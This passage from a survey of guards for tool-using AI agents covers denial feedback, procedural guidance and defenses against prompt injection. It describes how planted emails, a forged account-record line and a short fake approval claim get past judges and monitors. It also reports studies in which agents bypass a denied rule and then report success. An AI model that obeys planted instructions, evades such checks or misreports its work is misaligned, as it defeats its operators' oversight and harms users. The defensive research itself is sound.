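
ToolSafe reduced the attack success rate to between 3% and 10%, but Kimi and Gemini no longer completed most of their ordinary tasks. With TRIAD, 6% to 11% of attacks succeeded, and all four agents completed more tasks than without a guard. The loop of feedback and replanning doesn't seem to be enough by itself, because the same loop did far worse with ToolSafe's judge (third column). Sun and colleagues designed both TRIAD and the comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing.

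Feedback can also do harm. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that recovery advice placed next to a denial can lead agents to bypass the rule and report success, even when everyone involved is honest. They also found that removing the advice prevents most such cases. Useful feedback therefore has to point to actions the rule permits, as MENTOR's suggested calls do, not just to another way to finish the task.

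Operators also need a plan for agents that never find a permitted way to complete the task. The guard in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) allows a limited number of corrected attempts, then blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history.

### Guidance before the mistake

Some mistakes happen before the agent makes any tool call that a shield could block. A telecom agent may have to diagnose a fault, give the customer an instruction and check the result, in that order. If it skips the diagnosis and the customer changes a setting, blocking a later call can't undo the change. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) proves that even a perfect checker can keep an agent on a prescribed procedure only if the checker acts before every possible first departure from that procedure. A checker that acts only on calls that change data will miss a wrong instruction to the customer.

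PolicyGuide turns a company's policy into a graph of required steps. Before the agent answers each user message, a second language model finds the first incomplete step and adds an instruction about it to the agent's prompt. If the agent still proposes a call that would make an unauthorized change, the program removes the call and the second model gives further guidance.

The table shows the estimated chance that four runs of the same task all succeed, with GPT-5.4 in both roles. PolicyGuard, an earlier system by the same researchers, gives advice only when the agent proposes a change.

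| Domain | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The average over the three domains rose from 42% to 62%, mostly because of telecom. There, 54% of the policy's requirements prescribe an order of steps, compared with less than 5% in the other two domains. The gain in retail could be due to chance.

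Giving the agent the graph was not enough to match PolicyGuide. On 40 telecom tasks, the same measure was 25% without help, 32.5% with the graph in the agent's own prompt and 67.5% with PolicyGuide. It was 35% when the second model tracked progress using the original prose policy instead of the graph. On retail tasks, putting the graph in the agent's prompt lowered the measure from 57.5% to 35%.

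PolicyGuide does not guarantee that it will block every unauthorized call. After it removes one, it lets further ones through until the user's next message, so an agent that immediately repeats the call will succeed. This avoids endless refusals, but a strict rule such as the cap would need a separate gate. The guidance costs about $0.40 per conversation. The second model can also be wrong. Kang and colleagues audited 18 failed tasks and traced 10 to that model handing the customer over to a human too early.

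### Steering without a refusal

Token-level guidance avoids the refusal. This is usually harmless in chat text, even when guidance needlessly rewords a safe reply, but changing an action can cause problems. If masking removes every amount above $200, as in the earlier example, the assistant may write `transfer(Ana, 200)`. The prompt then contains a smaller transfer than the user requested and no mention of a limit.

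If the user asks why Ana received only $200, the assistant has no true explanation to give. It may admit that it doesn't know, or it may invent a reason. It may also try to send the missing $50, because the prompt doesn't forbid it. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that constraining a model's output could lead it to fabricate in the surrounding explanation instead, but they haven't tested this.

The nearest evidence comes from faulty tools. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials with six models. Agents recognized a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the correct format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had none. Like the wrong value, an altered transfer has nothing that marks it as unusual, and neither does a call that a shield replaces without telling the agent.

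Guidance works better when it changes the plan instead of the amount. If it leads the assistant to ask the user what to do before writing any transfer, the user can still decide. But the assistant can mention the cap in its question only if the cap is in its prompt.

Ray's argument about recorded traces applies to guidance too. A changed token changes everything that follows, including how users and tools respond. For example, a user who receives less than expected may ask again. A value function learned from unguarded runs doesn't reflect those responses.

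An operator can keep the steering and still inform the agent by adding a note to the prompt whenever guidance changes a call. The assistant could then explain the $200 payment truthfully. It could also react to the note as it would to a refusal, for example by looking for a way to send Ana the remaining $50.

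## When the agent's input is hostile

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in text that a language model will read, hoping the model will follow them instead of its user's. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent opens during an ordinary task. The email assistant reads mail from anyone, so its operator has to know which guarantees still hold when a stranger has written part of the prompt.

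### Facts the attacker can't change

The guarantees for the cap and revocation rules still hold, because the shield takes the day's total and the revocation from its own records, which a planted message can't change. Ray likewise points out that the attack changes only the text that a judge reads, and these checks don't use that text. The attacker can still get whatever the rules allow, such as a first transfer of $499.

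Even without an attacker, a check can fail if it relies on facts supplied by the model. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, agents proposed changes to records that other programs could alter in the meantime, and a check compared version numbers to detect such alterations. When the check used the version number that the model had written in its proposal, it let unsafe changes through in 4.9% of decisions, because models sometimes wrote a number they had not been shown and it happened to match the new version. When the check used the number that the surrounding program had stored, it let no unsafe changes through. An attacker who can influence what the model writes might cause such errors deliberately.

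### Replaying rules on recorded attacks

A check on the trace is also at risk if an attacker can write part of the trace. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* examines this by replaying recorded runs through a standard monitoring program. Its five generic rules cover destroying data, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out and changing settings. Each requires an earlier approval, for example

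G(destructive(a) → once approved(a))

The recordings came from AgentDojo, where GPT-4o was the agent, and from STAC, a set of 483 attacks, each combining tool calls that look harmless individually.

| Recorded runs | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 71.8% | none in the set |
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| AgentDojo, banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo, travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

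The AgentDojo attack figures include only attacks that had succeeded. The 29.3% figure comes from 36 of 123 runs, so the true rate could be between 22% and 38%.

These results provide little evidence about temporal logic, because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. The user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later. Each rule therefore flagged every action of the kind it covered, as a list of keywords would have done. Approvals are common in recordings from τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, where users gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of conversations.

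A more specific rule flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. It flagged 24% of harmless banking runs, compared with 44% for the generic rule about money, but it also flagged fewer successful attacks, 70.0% instead of 79.2%.

However, the monitor looked for known payees in text that an attacker could partly write. When the researchers added one line in the format of an account record, the monitor accepted the attacker's account as known in 94% of the banking runs it had flagged. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99% of flagged runs. The added line worked on the monitor directly, so the attack did not depend on deceiving a language model.

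The researchers then changed the rules to accept a name only from the result of a lookup the agent itself made. The planted lines no longer had an effect, and the rules flagged exactly as many attacks and harmless runs as before. Without planted lines, the two versions performed identically, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the weakness in the original rules. The new version still fails if the attacker controls the account service or can forge a matching lookup.

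Because the study ran no live agents, its results also have the limits of replayed recordings described earlier.

### How far an attacker can shift a judge

The personal-data rule needs a judge to decide whether a call breaks it, and the judge may read text written by an attacker. Ray considers an attacker who knows the judge's scoring function and threshold and can change a limited amount of the text the judge sees, such as by adding a few words to a tool result. The changes don't affect the proposed call or whether it breaks the rule.

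Let η be the most that such changes can raise the judge's miss rate at any threshold. Suppose the operator has calibrated the gate on ordinary examples, so that a task of H steps has a risk of at most δ of including a violation. Under attack, the risk is at most

min(1, δ + Hη)

Calibration keeps the miss rate at each step at or below δ/H, and the attacker can raise it to at most δ/H + η. The proof adds these per-step risks over H steps, so the total risk is at most δ + Hη.

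In the earlier calibration example, the assistant sends 20 emails per task and the operator accepts a 10% risk, which allows a miss rate of 0.5% per forbidden email. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by one percentage point, the limit on the risk rises from 10% to 30%. An increase of 4.5 points raises the limit to 100%, so the certificate no longer guarantees anything.

The true risk can come close to this limit. If all 20 emails broke the rule and the judge had an independent 1.5% chance of missing each one, at least one would get through in 26% of tasks.

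### What stricter calibration costs

The operator can restore the original certificate by calibrating to a miss rate of δ/H − η instead of δ/H, so that the attacker can raise the rate to δ/H at most. This works only if η has a verified upper limit below δ/H. In the example, if the attacker can add 0.3 percentage points, the target falls to 0.2%. The operator then needs at least 499 forbidden emails for calibration instead of 199. With fewer, the gate must block everything.

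A stricter target also causes more false blocks. With the earlier judge that gives high, medium or low scores, a miss rate of 10% on a single email required a false-block rate of 20%. If an attacker can add five percentage points to the miss rate, the gate has to aim for 5%, which raises the false-block rate to 60%. If the attacker can add ten points or more, this method blocks every email.

Ray's tests suggest that real judges are much easier to mislead than this method allows for. Ray took the 35 attacker goals from AgentDojo, added a 16-token claim of prior approval to each, and blocked anything that a judge scored at 0.5 or higher. For 8 of 11 judges, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The table shows six of the 11.

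| Judge | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 11% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14% | 51% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 29% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | 14% |

The changes for Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be due to chance. An email judge as easy to mislead as the other eight would exceed the 0.5% allowance by a factor of at least 40, so stricter calibration could not restore the certificate.

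The two Claude judges missed fewer goals after the change, but this doesn't certify them either, because testing particular rewrites can only give a lower bound on η, and calibration requires an upper bound.

A calibrated gate can fail in the same way. In a separate test on Ray's selected tool calls, a gate using Qwen2.5-3B with a target miss rate of 10% missed 3.7% of forbidden calls, but it missed 88.9% under the most effective rewrite tested.

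### Learned scores and adaptive attacks

Learned guidance is vulnerable in the same way if its score depends on text that an attacker can write. A planted message that raised the estimated value of "oncology" to 0.9 would do the same damage as the mislabeled training emails described earlier: the word would be about as likely as it is without guidance. The earlier tests of filtering with random noise don't measure resistance to such attacks, because noise affects good and bad tokens alike, while an attacker looks for errors that favor the bad ones.

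Good results against known attacks, such as SafeDecoding's against jailbreaks, also don't show what happens when the attacker adapts. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote planted text, using only information about which attempts succeeded. A classifier trained to recognize injected instructions stopped all the fixed attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Five of the ten defenses tested stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on that agent, but adapted attacks got past all of these except the rule-based Progent.

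### Who gave the instruction

A judge may do better if it knows where an instruction came from. Ray's test, described earlier, used 123 pairs of identical tool calls. Both members of a pair contained the same two pieces of text, and Ray swapped only the labels marking which text came from the user and which from a tool. The largest of three judges usually rated the unauthorized call as riskier, while the two smaller ones rarely or never did.

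The labels in the experiment were correct, and none of the inputs were designed to make the judge ignore them. The results show that some judges can take the source into account, but not that they will do so under attack. Two other designs build privileges or the origin of data into the program, so enforcement doesn't depend on a judge using a label.

### Limiting privileges

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent to the tool calls its current task needs. Its policy is a set of rules that allow or forbid calls by tool name and arguments. Forbidding rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written.

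The permissions an agent needs can change as it works. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack, so the agent needs permission to read those emails and post there. One of them contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would also require a new permission.

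After a tool result, the language model can propose a new policy P′ to replace the current policy P. An SMT solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of calls that P allows. If so, the new policy allows nothing that the old one forbade, and it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. Planted text therefore can't expand the agent's permissions unless the approver agrees. But the solver can't distinguish the useful Slack request from the malicious forwarding request, since both expand the policy, so the approver has to.

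With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before. In these tests, the program automatically approved every expansion of permissions to imitate a careless user, so the low rates show that the model wrote good policies but are not evidence for the guarantee that permissions grow only with informed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent to loosen its own rules, which automatic approval would permit.

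When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to examine. Keeping the first policy unchanged for the whole task also worked fairly well, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding.

Progent doesn't prevent harm done through calls the task needs, such as booking a hotel the attacker has promoted. It also doesn't check what the agent tells the user, and the remaining DTap attacks on LeanGuard succeeded through what the agent said.

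### Planning before reading

CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it divides the work between two models. The planning model sees only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions, and writes a Python program that makes the tool calls. A second model processes emails and other untrusted data but has no access to privileged tools.

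Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarize this morning's emails and send the summary to Ben. The plan reads the emails, has the second model summarize them and calls `send_email` with Ben as the recipient. An instruction planted in an email to transfer money can't add a transfer to the plan, because the planning model never reads it. Untrusted data can affect only which of the plan's existing branches the program takes and what values it passes to the tools.

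Those values can still do harm. The planted text might put a false statement in the summary, or determine the recipient if the plan takes the address from an email. CaMeL therefore also tracks which data each value came from and can apply rules to it, such as allowing private data to go only to people authorized to read it.

Protection that works for one agent doesn't automatically extend to several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent got data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. All three used CaMeL. The coordinator treated the summary as untrusted, but the notification agent received it as part of its instructions and so trusted it. An instruction planted in the database then made the notification agent email private data to an outsider. Their solution is to send instructions and untrusted data through separate channels.

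In tests with several cooperating agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with separate channels. These tests used no rules about data, so they measured only the protection from fixing the plan in advance.

These defenses lower task success. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares its own system with adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but its agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Agents with Progent and SecureClaw each completed 59, and Progent let through 20 more attacks than SecureClaw. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the drop in task success from their multi-agent version tended to be smaller with more capable models and was modest for the strongest.

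Some requests are hard to plan without reading untrusted text, such as a request to do whatever Ana's email says. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often on such open-ended requests than on requests that name the action. Progent can handle open-ended requests by expanding the policy after the agent has read the text, but the user's protection then depends on whoever approves the expansion.
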